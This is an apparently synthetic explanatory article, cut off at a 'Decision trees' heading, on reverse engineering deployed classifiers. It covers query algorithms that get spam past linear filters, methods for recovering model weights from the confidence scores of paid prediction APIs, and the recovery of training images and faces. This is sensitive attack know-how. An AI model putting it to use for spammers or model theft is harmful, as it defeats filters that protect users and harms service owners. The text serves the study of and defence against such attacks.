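# Reverse engineering a deployed classifier from its outputs, and the changes to support vector machines meant to resist it

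## What an attacker can learn by querying a classifier

Reverse engineering a classifier, or model extraction, means using its outputs to recover its parameters or build a working copy. A classifier is a function that takes a list of features describing an input and returns a class. For a spam filter, the features might be the words in an email, and the classes are spam and legitimate mail. Once a classifier is in service, outsiders can usually send it inputs and see its outputs. In *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) give the simple example of a spammer who opens a dummy account with a public email provider and sends it test messages, each of which is a query to the provider's spam filter.

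In this field, positive means malicious and negative means legitimate, so a false negative is an attack that got through. Spammers and malware authors want false negatives, and knowing the classifier helps them with evasion, which means changing a malicious input until the classifier accepts it. Other attackers want a copy of the model to save money. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) looked at companies that rent out trained models and charge by the query. Google's minimum price was 50 cents per 1,000 queries, and a customer who owns a copy can stop paying. A competitor may also want a copy, since designing a model and collecting its training data can cost far more than the final training run. Companies that rent out models can't easily prevent copying because, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey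 of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, customers need the same interface that the attacker uses.

### From perfect knowledge to queries

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the study of attacks on learned classifiers to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treats spam filtering as a game. The filter is naive Bayes, which takes the ratio of each word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail and adds up the logarithms of these ratios. The spammer knows everything about the filter, including every probability and the threshold. In the simplest version of the game, the spammer can only add words. Each added word subtracts one point from the spammer's score and an accepted spam adds 20, so the spammer can add up to 20 words per message without a net loss.

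The experiment used mail from a linguistics mailing list that had received 481 spams. The filter missed 94 of them when they were unaltered, and all 481 once the spammer had added the best available words. Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that estimates how likely each incoming message is to be a disguised spam, and it missed 93.

Both results assume perfect knowledge of the opponent. The spammer knew the filter's probabilities, and the improved filter was given the spammer's costs and strategy. The 481 out of 481 result is good evidence of how much such knowledge helps a spammer, but it doesn't show how hard the knowledge is to get. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called the assumption unrealistic and asked what an attacker could learn by sending queries. They gave an answer for linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes.

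### Linear classifiers and support vector machines

Take a filter with two features: $x_1$ counts how often "free" appears in a message, and $x_2$ how often "meeting" does. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds a constant, and takes the class from the sign of the total:

$$f(x) = \text{sign}(w \cdot x + b), \qquad w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = -3$. A message with three "free" and one "meeting" has a total of $6 - 1 - 3 = 2$, which is positive, so it goes to the spam folder. The decision boundary is the set of points where the total is zero, here the line $x_2 = 2x_1 - 3$. The weights determine the line's slope, $-w_1/w_2$, while changing $b$ shifts the line without turning it. Some authors write the rule as $w \cdot x > T$, where the threshold $T$ equals $-b$; this is equivalent except possibly for points exactly on the line. With more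 features, the line becomes a plane or a hyperplane, but the formula stays the same.

Many lines may separate the same training data. A support vector machine (SVM) picks the one with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training point. Real data seldom separate cleanly, so the usual version permits violations at a price. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, write the training problem as

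$$\min_{w,b,\xi} \ \tfrac{1}{2}\, w \cdot w + C \sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i(w \cdot x_i + b) \geq 1 - \xi_i, \quad \xi_i \geq 0$$

where $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$, the class of training point $x_i$. If there are no violations, the nearest points have totals of exactly $+1$ or $-1$ and lie at distance $1/\|w\|$ from the boundary, so a short $w$ means a wide margin. The slack $\xi_i$ measures how far point $i$ falls short of the margin, and $C$ is the price of falling short. A large $C$ buys fewer violations with a narrower margin.

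The solution always has the form $w = \sum_i \alpha_i y_i x_i$, with each $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$. Points well beyond the margin have $\alpha_i = 0$, and the owner could delete them from the training set without moving the boundary. The points that do count are the support vectors, which lie on the margin or violate it. (Biggio and colleagues call the violators error vectors.)

Putting this sum into the classifier gives a formula that uses the training points only through their inner products with the new input. The designer can replace the inner product by some other similarity function, called a kernel:

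$$f(x) = \text{sign}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k(x_i, x) + b\Big)$$

A kernel lets the boundary curve. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $k(x, x') = \exp(-\gamma \|x - x'\|^2)$, which is close to 1 for near-identical inputs and close to 0 for distant ones, so the class of a new email depends mostly on the support vectors that resemble it.

To copy a linear SVM, an attacker needs to recover only one weight per feature and a constant, but the parameters of a kernel SVM are the support vectors, their coefficients and $b$. The support vectors are training examples, so they may include private emails. Tramèr and colleagues found that extracting a kernel logistic regression model, which is closely related to a kernel SVM, revealed significant information about individual training points.

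### Where the attacker starts

People usually call an attacker who can only send queries "black-box". Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, object that the term covers very different situations. Such attackers differ in at least four ways: what they know about the features, what they know about the type of model, what kind of answer they receive, and how many queries they can make.

Lowd and Meek, like Nelson and colleagues, assume that the attacker knows all the features and can query any combination of their values. Both groups admit that this may not hold in practice. A spammer sends emails, for example, and may not know how the provider's software turns them into features. But complete ignorance is also unlikely. Biggio and Roli give the example of a malware detector that monitors programs as they run. An attacker has to know at least that it does this, because adding code that never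 executes will not affect it. With image classifiers, the features are often just the pixels.

The attacker may or may not know what type of model the target is, such as an SVM with a Gaussian kernel. In 2016, for example, Google did not disclose which training algorithm its prediction service used. An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm can still train a surrogate, a model of some other type that imitates the target, and test whether inputs that fool the surrogate also fool the target. Biggio and colleagues advise designers to assume that the attacker knows at least the features and the learning algorithm, because a defence that depends on keeping them secret fails once the attacker learns them.

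How much an attacker learns from each query depends on whether the classifier returns only a label or also a score, which is a number that expresses how strongly it favours that label. A label from a two-class filter carries at most one bit, so $k$ queries can distinguish at most $2^k$ classifiers. Determining 100 independent weights to ten bits each therefore takes at least 1,000 labels in the worst case, however the attacker chooses the queries. A score with many decimal places can carry much more information. Tramèr and colleagues found that their label-only attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as their score-based ones (the large gaps were for neural networks and multi-class regressions). Withholding scores therefore increases the number of queries needed for extraction but does not prevent it.

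Some services return more than a score. If their explanations include the gradient, which is how fast $w \cdot x + b$ changes with each input feature, then one query is enough to recover a linear classifier, because that gradient is $w$. Oksuz and colleagues use this case to argue that hiding the parameters offers little protection when the outputs are detailed enough.

Fees, rate limits and the risk of being noticed also limit how many queries an attacker can make. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, reports that recent methods can evade a classifier with typically fewer than 1,000 queries. At Google's 2016 minimum price, 1,000 queries would have cost 50 cents. All of this assumes that the same query always gets the same answer, which a randomised classifier is designed to prevent.

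### Parameters, copies and single inputs

An attacker with a given level of access might want the classifier's parameters, a copy whose outputs match the classifier's, or just one malicious input that it fails to detect. These goals differ a lot in difficulty, and success at one doesn't imply success at the others.

Recovering parameters runs into a limit that has nothing to do with the budget. Multiply $w$ and $b$ by the same positive number $c$:

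$$\text{sign}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b) = \text{sign}\big(c\,(w \cdot x + b)\big) = \text{sign}(w \cdot x + b)$$

A filter with weights $(20, -10)$ and constant $-30$ labels every possible message exactly as the filter with $(2, -1)$ and $-3$ does, so an attacker can learn from labels only the ratios between the parameters and which side of the boundary is positive. Lowd and Meek therefore set one weight to $1$ or $-1$ and measure the others against it. Training does fix the length of an SVM's weight vector, by scaling the weights so that the margin lies at totals of $+1$ and $-1$, but the label is the same on both sides of the margin's edge, so an attacker cannot locate that edge from labels.

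Scores can reveal the scale of the weights. If the service returns the probability $1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$, as logistic regression does, the message with three "free" and one "meeting" gets 0.88 from the first filter and 0.999999998 from the scaled-up one. For neural networks, even scores leave some ambiguity. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, note that in a common type of network, multiplying everything going into a hidden unit by $c$ and dividing everything coming out by $c$ gives identical behaviour. So does reordering the units. Their strictest realistic goal is therefore a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output as the target on every input. For most purposes the missing scale doesn't matter to the attacker, because it doesn't affect which emails pass.

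A copy can fall well short of equivalence and still be useful, but how to measure its quality depends on the attacker's goal. Accuracy is the share of inputs the copy classifies correctly, and fidelity is the share on which it gives the same answer as the target, right or wrong. If a two-class target is right 90% of the time, a copy that repeats all its mistakes has 90% accuracy and 100% fidelity, while a copy that is always right has 100% accuracy and 90% fidelity. A third copy that is also 90% accurate, but wrong on different inputs, agrees with the target only 80% of the time. Accuracy matters to an attacker who wants a free replacement for a paid service, while one preparing an evasion needs fidelity because they hope to exploit the target's mistakes.

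Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a classifier of clothing images, using the target's own training set and varying only the random elements of training. The copies agreed with the target on 93.4% of ordinary test images, but on only 67.1% of images altered to fool the target and 60.2% of random noise images. A single fidelity figure, usually measured on ordinary test data, can therefore greatly overstate how often a copy agrees with the target on the unusual inputs an attacker intends to use. Tramèr and colleagues address this by reporting two error rates, one on test data and one on points drawn uniformly from the whole feature space.

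An attacker may need very little of this to get one input through. If the spammer takes the earlier message with three "free" and one "meeting" and adds "meeting" one word at a time, the totals are 1, then 0 (which counts as positive), then $-1$, so the third query gets through. The spammer has used three labels and still doesn't know either weight. The problem is harder in practice because the message must still sell the product, so the spammer wants an accepted input as close as possible to the original.

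Nelson and colleagues proved that evading a classifier with nearly the smallest possible change to an input can be much easier than reverse engineering it. They studied classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Recovering the boundary of such a region can take a number of queries exponential in the number of features. Finding an accepted input that requires nearly the smallest change takes only polynomially many, if the size of the change is measured as a weighted sum of the changes to each feature. The proof assumes a strong attacker, who knows the features and can query any point, and a classifier that stays fixed. Still, a defender who shows that nobody can recover the parameters has not shown that nobody can evade the classifier.

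Real attackers may not use either kind of calculation. NIST describes a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues identified 100 evasion attempts among 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. The phishers had relied on cropping, masking and blurring images rather than on optimisation.

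## Spam filters: finding the weights with yes-or-no queries

The spammer who kept adding "meeting" until the message passed could not tell whether a smaller change would have worked. Lowd and Meek formalized this problem as adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE), in which an attacker who sees only labels has to find an accepted input as close as possible to the one they want to send. The attacker starts with one example that the filter blocks and one that it accepts, both of which a spammer can easily get.

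### The cost of a disguise

Let $x^a$ be the email that makes the best sales pitch. Lowd and Meek measure how far any other message $x$ falls short of it with a linear cost function:

$$a(x) = \sum_i a_i\,|x_i - x_i^a|$$

Here $a_i$ is the amount that changing feature $i$ by one unit adds to the cost. It is higher for the product's name than for most other words, because removing the name hurts the pitch more. If every $a_i$ is 1 and the features record which words are present, the cost is the number of words the spammer adds or removes.

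The minimal adversarial cost (MAC) is the cost of the cheapest input that the classifier $c$ accepts:

$$\text{MAC}(c, a) = \min_{x\,:\,c(x)\,=\,\text{negative}} a(x)$$

A family of classifiers is ACRE $k$-learnable if some algorithm always finds an accepted input whose adversarial cost is at most $k$ times the MAC, and its number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features and the number of digits needed to write down the classifier and the two starting examples. If the best disguise changes 10 words, an algorithm with $k = 2$ may return one that changes up to 20.

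The attacker can succeed at this while knowing almost nothing about how the classifier treats most inputs. If all accepted messages are equally good for the attacker, the accepted example they started with will do, and they need no queries. But for some classifiers, no algorithm is efficient. Suppose a filter looks at $n$ words and accepts exactly two combinations of them. The attacker has one, and the other is far better for them. Every wrong guess gets the same answer, "blocked", so the attacker can only search through up to $2^n$ combinations. Lowd and Meek's positive results are for linear classifiers, whose answers reveal much more.

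### Measuring one weight against another

For example, suppose a filter blocks an input when $2x_1 + x_2 > 10$, where both features can take any real value. The attacker knows that the filter is linear, but not the weights $(2, 1)$ or the threshold of 10. They have one blocked input, $(6, 4)$, with a weighted sum of 16, and one accepted input, $(1, 2)$, with a weighted sum of 4. Lowd and Meek's algorithm then goes as follows.

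1. Find two inputs that differ in one feature and in label. Starting from the blocked input, the attacker changes one feature at a time to its value in the accepted input. Changing $x_1$ from 6 to 1 gives $(1, 4)$, which the filter accepts. So $x_1$ matters, and its weight is positive, because the larger value was the blocked one. The scale is arbitrary, so the attacker sets $w_1 = 1$.
2. Close in on the boundary by binary search. With $x_2$ held at 4, the filter blocks $x_1 = 3.5$, accepts 2.25, accepts 2.875, and so on. The interval shrinks towards $x_1 = 3$.
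3. Step back one unit in $x_1$, to $(2, 4)$. The filter accepts this input, and the attacker knows how far it is from being blocked: exactly one unit of $x_1$.
4. Search along every other feature. The attacker raises $x_2$ from 4 and finds that the label changes at 6. Two units of $x_2$ have the same effect as one unit of $x_1$, so $w_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

The point $(3, 4)$ is on the boundary, so the threshold is $3 + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot 4 = 5$. The attacker's rule, $x_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_2 > 5$, labels every input the same way as the original.

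The algorithm steps back from the boundary so that it can measure the size of each weight. At the boundary, a tiny change in any feature that matters can flip the label, which reveals the sign of its weight but not the size. From one unit away, a feature that has to change by $t_i$ to flip the label has weight $1/t_i$. The weight is negative if lowering the feature, rather than raising it, flips the label. If neither a very large increase nor a very large decrease has any effect, the algorithm sets the weight to zero.

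The algorithm needs few queries. Finding the starting pair takes at most one query per feature. Each further query in a binary search halves the remaining error, so about ten more per feature improve the precision a thousandfold.

Refusing to answer queries close to the boundary, as a designer might do to hinder the search, can make the search easier. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) compares this policy with refusing queries at a fixed rate. To reconstruct the boundary with error $\varepsilon$, an attacker needs a number of queries proportional to $d/\varepsilon$ under the fixed rate (in the worst case over how the queries are distributed), but only to $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ if the refusals cluster at the boundary, ignoring smaller factors. The quantity $d$ measures the complexity of the classifier family and is $n + 1$ for linear classifiers with $n$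 features. Clustered refusals probably help because the attacker can infer from each one that the boundary is near.

An attacker who has the weights can easily find a low-cost disguise. Under a linear cost, the attacker only needs to change the feature with the highest ratio of weight to unit cost, $|w_i|/a_i$, because getting the same reduction in score from any other feature would cost at least as much. Suppose the spammer wants to send $(6, 4)$, which is 6 points over the threshold, and both unit costs are 1. Lowering $x_1$ by 3 costs 3, while lowering $x_2$ by 6 costs 6, so the spammer changes $x_1$. If the unit cost of $x_1$ were 3, lowering it by 3 would cost 9, and the spammer would change $x_2$ instead.

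Linear classifiers with continuous features are therefore ACRE $(1+\varepsilon)$-learnable for any $\varepsilon > 0$, so the attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as they like. *Evasion Attack of Multi-Class Linear Classifiers* (Xiao, Stibor and Eckert, 2012) extended the attack to linear classifiers with more than two classes.

### Words that are either present or absent

Many spam filters record only whether a word appears, so each feature is Boolean (0 or 1). The attacker can only add or remove whole words, so they can't approach the boundary gradually or step back from it by a known amount. Lowd and Meek proved that in this setting it can be very hard to find out even whether a word ever affects the label.

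Suppose three words have weights 3, 5 and 9, the threshold is 14, and a fourth word has weight 0.5. The fourth word can change a label only if the other words total more than 13.5 and at most 14. Their weights are whole numbers, so they must total exactly 14, as $5 + 9$ does. If the threshold were 13, no combination would total 13, so the fourth word would never matter. Deciding whether some of a list of whole numbers add up to a given target is the subset sum problem. It is NP-complete, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would also yield one for a huge class of other problems believed to be intractable. An attacker who could always tell whether a word matters could solve subset sum, so the attacker's problem is at least as hard.

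This protection is weaker than it sounds. The hard cases of subset sum involve very large numbers, and a real filter's weights may not be that large. More importantly, a spammer doesn't have to solve the problem, because he can usually ignore a word that matters only in combination with one strange set of other words.

Lowd and Meek gave an algorithm that treats all changes as equally undesirable and finds a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from the accepted message and lists how it differs from the ideal spam. They try undoing each change, and also replacing two changes with a single new one, keeping any result the filter still accepts. Each success shortens the list by one change, and the attacker stops when neither step works any more.

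For example, suppose the ideal spam is 12 points over the threshold, and the first disguise has five changes worth 2.9 points each, or 14.5 in total. Undoing any one of them leaves 11.6, less than the 12 needed. But suppose two other words are worth 6 points each. Replacing two of the old changes (5.8 points) with one of these words leaves four changes worth 14.7. A second swap of this kind leaves three changes, worth 6, 6 and 2.9, and the attacker can then undo the 2.9-point change. The attacker never sees these numbers, only whether each trial message gets through.

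To see why the algorithm can't stop at more than twice the minimum, let the spam need $u$ points and let the best disguise use $m$ changes. The strongest of these is worth at least $u/m$. Now suppose the algorithm has stopped at a disguise with more than $2m$ changes. Since no single change can be undone, the total falls below $u$ when any one is left out. At least $2m$ changes remain, enough for $m$ pairs, and together these pairs are worth less than $u$. Some pair must then be worth less than $u/m$, so the attacker could replace it with the strongest change from the best disguise and the message would still pass. That contradicts the assumption that the algorithm had stopped. (Lowd and Meek's full proof also deals with changes that the two disguises share.)

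The proof relies on all changes having the same price. With unequal prices, swapping two changes for one might make the disguise more expensive.

### The Hotmail experiment

Lowd and Meek tested the algorithm on two filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteer recipients had labelled as spam or legitimate. The messages yielded almost 290,000 Boolean features. The first filter was naive Bayes, and the second was maximum entropy, which is logistic regression. The second has the same weights-and-threshold form as the first, but training chooses all its weights together to predict the label. Both filters blocked 10% of the legitimate test mail, although some of these errors came from inconsistent labelling.

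The simulated spammer didn't know the full feature list. Depending on the setting, they could add or remove words from one of three lists: 23,000 words from an English dictionary, the 1,000 English words most common in the training mail, or 1,000 random English words from the filter's features. But to find the first pair of messages that had different labels and differed in only one feature, they could use any token in the bodies of the two starting emails. Every change carried a penalty of one unit. Lowd and Meek ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list.

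| Filter | Words available | Median changes | Median cost relative to the minimum | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 frequent | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
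| Maximum entropy | 1,000 frequent | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The median cost was within 17% of the minimum in every setting, and the worst was 50% above it, compared with the theorem's limit of 100%. The spammer gained little from knowing more of the features, since the short word lists worked almost as well as the dictionary and needed roughly a tenth of the queries.

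These figures leave out the runs that failed to start. In 16.3% of the runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% of those against maximum entropy, the attacker never found a first pair of messages, because features outside the body of the email outweighed everything the attacker could change. If these runs count as failures, the guaranteed share of runs that ended within 17% of the minimum falls from half to about 42% for naive Bayes and 36% for maximum entropy. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could probably get started by editing the subject line or choosing another pair of emails. That seems plausible, but they didn't test it.

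The query counts are a bigger practical problem. Sending 261,000 test emails is a lot for disguising one message, and the largest run took over six million, though Lowd and Meek's conference poster called the counts reasonable because a spammer can send many queries in parallel. The algorithm was designed to make proofs easy, not to minimize queries, so the experiment shows what is possible but not how few queries a spammer would need.

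Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, used the same data to study a more efficient attack, in which the spammer builds a list of words that will help many different messages get through. The spammer first finds a message that the filter only just blocks, then adds one dictionary word at a time and lists any word that gets the message accepted. A more thorough version also ranks these good words by pairing them with words typical of spam. If the barely blocked message passes with both words added, the good word outweighs the spam word.

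With about 4,300 queries, the simple version found words effective enough that adding 20 of them would get half of all blocked spam past the maximum entropy filter. Against naive Bayes, it used about 3,100 queries, and the spammer would need to add 59 words. The ranked version reduced these numbers to 9 and 29 words but took over 60,000 queries. Whether the extra queries are worthwhile depends on the size of the target. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million emails through, but thought even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

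Maximum entropy missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but it was easier to fool because it had a few very large weights that an attacker could exploit after finding them. Its single most helpful word provided 63% of the reduction in spam score that the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes.

Spammers could also do fairly well with no queries. Lowd and Meek ranked words by how much more often they appear in ordinary English than in a public archive of spam, which is close to how naive Bayes computes its weights. With the best choice of English text, adding 112 words to each message would get half of the blocked spam past naive Bayes, and adding 149 would get half past maximum entropy. But without queries, a spammer wouldn't know which text to choose. Reuters news articles were the best choice against naive Bayes, but with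 them a spammer would need 735 words against maximum entropy.

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. Adding words from the simple attack's lists to spam made naive Bayes block 63% less of it and maximum entropy nearly 100% less. After the filters were retrained on messages disguised in this way, both blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. However, the spammer in this test kept using the old lists, so the test did not measure how quickly a spammer could find new ones that worked.

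### Evasion without learning the boundary

All these methods depend on the classifier being linear. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, required only that the region on one side of the boundary be convex. The blocked region is convex if a filter blocks a message only when several linear tests all flag it, and the accepted region is convex if a flag from any one test is enough to block it. An anomaly detector that accepts everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour also has a convex accepted region.

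When the blocked region is convex, the attacker can use what Nelson and colleagues call multi-line search. The search starts from the input the attacker wants to send and considers all inputs that cost at most $C$. Under a linear cost, these inputs form a diamond with two corners per feature. At each corner, only one feature has changed, up or down, by the most that $C$ allows. If the filter blocks all the corners, then by convexity it blocks everything between them, so any input it accepts must cost more than $C$. If it accepts a corner, the attacker has found an accepted input that costs $C$. Either way, one round of queries narrows the range in which the minimal cost can lie.

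We can try this on the earlier filter, which blocks $(6, 4)$ and every other point with $2x_1 + x_2 > 10$. Changing either feature by one unit adds 1 to the cost, and the attacker knows only that the minimal cost is between 2 and 8.

- At a cost of 4, the corners are $(10, 4)$, $(2, 4)$, $(6, 8)$ and $(6, 0)$. The filter accepts $(2, 4)$, so the minimum is at most 4.
- At 2.83, it blocks all four corners, so the minimum is higher than that.
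- At 3.36, it accepts $(2.64, 4)$.

The true minimum is 3, and the attacker now has a disguise whose cost they know is within 19% of it. Each cost tested is the geometric mean of the current bounds, because the aim is to get within a given ratio of the minimum. The attacker never estimated a weight. They can also save queries by stopping each round at the first accepted corner. If the filter blocks a corner at a cost where it accepts another, they can drop the blocked direction, because convexity rules out any lower-cost disguise there. With these savings and the corners tried in a fixed order, the example takes six queries.

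For $D$ features, the search takes at most $2DL$ queries, where $L$ is the number of rounds needed to get from the initial bounds $C^+$ and $C^-$ to within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$:

$$L = \left\lceil \log_2 \frac{\log_2 (C^-/C^+)}{\log_2(1+\varepsilon)} \right\rceil$$

Nelson and colleagues also gave a version that follows one direction for about $\sqrt{L}$ steps before checking the others. It needs on the order of $L + \sqrt{L}\,D$ queries, and they proved that any method needs at least $D$ or $L$ queries, whichever is larger, to guarantee success. In practice, the improvement may be modest. With 1,000 features, bounds a factor of 1,000 apart and a target of 1%, $L$ is 10. The simple search then takes at most 20,000 queries, and the proven limit for the improved version is about 16,000.

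The filter blocks almost all of these queries. Each round of the simple search ends at the first accepted corner, so the attacker gets at most 10 acceptances in the whole search. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that counting every query equally is unrealistic, because a flagged query can trigger rate limits, a block or a human review, and even a few hundred may alert the defender. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that searching outwards from the desired attack makes the attacker's intentions easier to infer, but they ignored this because they wanted to know what the best possible attack could do.

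A convex accepted region is harder to search, because the diamond can touch it between two corners while the filter blocks every corner. Nelson and colleagues adapt an existing algorithm that moves through the accepted region by repeatedly picking a random line through the current point and jumping to a random accepted point on that line. After roughly $D^3$ jumps, the point is almost equally likely to be anywhere in the region. The algorithm collects about $D$ such points, averages them, and cuts the region at that average, discarding the side farther from the diamond's centre. Each cut typically removes at least a third of the volume. After about $D$ cuts, the algorithm has either found an accepted input inside the diamond or shown that there very probably isn't one.

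Multiplying these together gives about $D^5$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is polynomial, so it counts as efficient in theory, but for 100 features it is already ten billion queries. The result shows that evasion doesn't require exponentially many queries when the accepted region is convex, but it doesn't give a spammer a usable attack.

### Costs that defeat the corner search

How well multi-line search works also depends on how the attacker measures changes to the input. A weighted sum of changes suits email, where each added or removed word makes the message worse. For images, researchers often use Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The inputs within a given Euclidean distance form a ball, and finding that the corners are blocked leaves most of it unexplored. With 100 features, a filter might block all 200 corners at distance 1 and still accept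 an input at a distance of just over 0.1.

Searching in more directions helps, but the number needed grows exponentially. Nelson and colleagues proved that for a convex blocked region and Euclidean cost, any algorithm needs in the worst case at least

$$\left(\frac{(1+\varepsilon)^2}{(1+\varepsilon)^2 - 1}\right)^{(D-2)/2}$$

queries to get within a factor of $1 + \varepsilon$ of the minimal cost. With 100 features and a target of 10%, this is more than $10^{37}$. An attacker who is content with twice the minimal cost still faces a bound of about 1.3 million, and with 1,000 features that bound is around $10^{62}$. If the cost is the largest change to any single feature, guaranteeing anything better than twice the minimum also takes exponentially many queries. These bounds don't apply when the accepted region is convex, where the random-walk method still works for both costs.

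An attacker who knows that the filter is linear can avoid the Euclidean bound by measuring the weights with line searches, as Lowd and Meek do, and then calculating the nearest point on the boundary. Learning the parameters can therefore be worthwhile, though it isn't always necessary. *Classifier Evasion*, by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, notes that recovering a linear boundary, unlike a general convex one, takes no more queries than evading it.

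The corner search wouldn't work on the Hotmail filters as it stands, because it needs features that can take fractional values. In 2010, according to Nelson and colleagues, Lowd and Meek's factor-of-two result was still the only one for linear classifiers with Boolean features. Even with continuous features, a spammer has to write an email that produces the desired feature values, and such an email may not exist. Nelson and colleagues also left open whether their results extend to SVMs with curved boundaries, and whether a classifier that answers at random takes more queries to evade.

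Hiding a filter's parameters does not by itself prevent evasion, so a defender who wants a guarantee has to show that a spammer would need too many queries to find a small change that gets a message through. Nelson and colleagues propose this standard, and their Euclidean bound is a result of this kind, but it is a worst case over all filters with a convex blocked region. It shows that some of these filters are extremely hard to evade with near-minimal changes, and a company's deployed filter may not be one of them. The bound also doesn't apply to spammers who accept larger changes. With 100 features, trying only the 200 corner directions is enough to find a change within about ten times the minimal Euclidean distance.

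## Paid prediction services: solving for the parameters from confidence scores

In 2016, paying customers of prediction services learned much more from each query than a spammer, who learns only whether a message got through. A customer of Amazon, Google, Microsoft or BigML could upload a data set, have the company train a model on it, and then send the model inputs over the internet. Tramèr and colleagues found that all four companies returned confidence scores along with the labels. BigML's scores had five decimal places, and Amazon's had 16 significant digits. Each answer gives an attacker an equation in the model's unknown parameters, so the attacker doesn't have to search for the decision boundary.

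### One equation per query

Every service in the study offered logistic regression, whose score is the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)})$. Anyone who knows $p$ can work back to the total:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and the service returned $p$, so only $w$ and $b$ are unknown, and the equation is linear in them. With $d$ features there are $d$ weights and one intercept, so $d + 1$ suitable queries determine the whole model.

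Suppose the model has $w = (2, -1)$ and $b = 0.5$, and the attacker sends three queries.

- At the origin, $(0, 0)$, the service returns 0.622. Since $\log(0.622/0.378) = 0.498$ and both features are zero, $b \approx 0.498$.
- At $(1, 0)$ it returns 0.924, which converts to 2.498. This is $w_1 + b$, so $w_1 \approx 2.000$.
- At $(0, 1)$ it returns 0.378, which converts to $-0.498$. This is $w_2 + b$, so $w_2 \approx -0.996$.

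The small errors occur only because the scores are given to three digits. From labels alone, the attacker would have learned only that the first two points are positive and the third is negative, and infinitely many lines classify the points that way.

Other points would work just as well, unless they all lie on one line (or, with more features, on one hyperplane). In that case the equations don't have a unique solution. Random points almost never have this problem, so the attacker can choose all the queries in advance and send them in one batch. The number of queries doesn't depend on the amount of training data. A customer could have Amazon train a model on an enormous data set and copy it after $d + 1$ predictions, which is bad for a company that hopes to recover its training costs from prediction fees.

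Tramèr and colleagues tried this on logistic regressions they had trained on six two-class data sets. They needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Each copy gave the same label as its target on every point they tested, and the probabilities differed by less than $10^{-9}$. At Google's minimum price, 113 queries would have cost about six cents.

These models are much smaller than a text classifier. For Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters, an attacker would need about 290,000 scores to solve for all the weights. But their simulated spammer, using only labels and the full dictionary, typically made nearly that many queries to get a single message past the naive Bayes filter.

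### More classes and more complicated models

When there are more than two classes, the most common form of logistic regression, called softmax, has a weight vector and an intercept for each class:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{w_i \cdot x + b_i}}{\sum_j e^{w_j \cdot x + b_j}}$$

With $c$ classes there are $c(d+1)$ unknowns, but each query returns $c$ probabilities. Tramèr and colleagues solved these equations numerically by adjusting a copy's parameters until its probabilities matched those returned by the target. Their main example was a model with five classes and 530 parameters that predicted race from census records. With 265 queries, the copy agreed with the target on 99.96% of test inputs, and with 530 it agreed on all of them. The computation took about three seconds on a laptop. In principle, $d + 1$ exact answers, here 106, are enough to determine everything that affects a softmax model's output,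 because the logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ is linear in the parameters.

The same numerical method works on small neural networks, though less reliably, because the fitting can stop at parameters that are only locally optimal. On the same census data, copying a network with 2,225 parameters to 99.96% agreement took 11,125 queries.

Solving the equations for a kernel logistic regression model also recovers training examples. Tramèr and colleagues built a model around 20 images of handwritten digits. They solved 50,000 equations, obtained from 5,000 queries that each returned ten probabilities, and recovered images that clearly resembled the originals. They then attacked a model built on 1,257 images, assuming it used only ten, and the recovered images looked like an average digit from each class.

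Even an incomplete extraction can help with other attacks. An earlier attack by Fredrikson and colleagues reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model by searching for the image that the model most confidently assigns to a given person. Through a query interface, this takes about 20,600 queries per face, or some 800,000 for all 40 people. Tramèr and colleagues first made a copy of the model with about 41,000 queries. That was only a tenth of the number of parameters, so the equations didn't determine the model, but the copy's probabilities were within about 0.001 of the target's. They then used the copy to reconstruct all 40 faces on their own computer, and the results looked the same as those from the real model.

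### Decision trees

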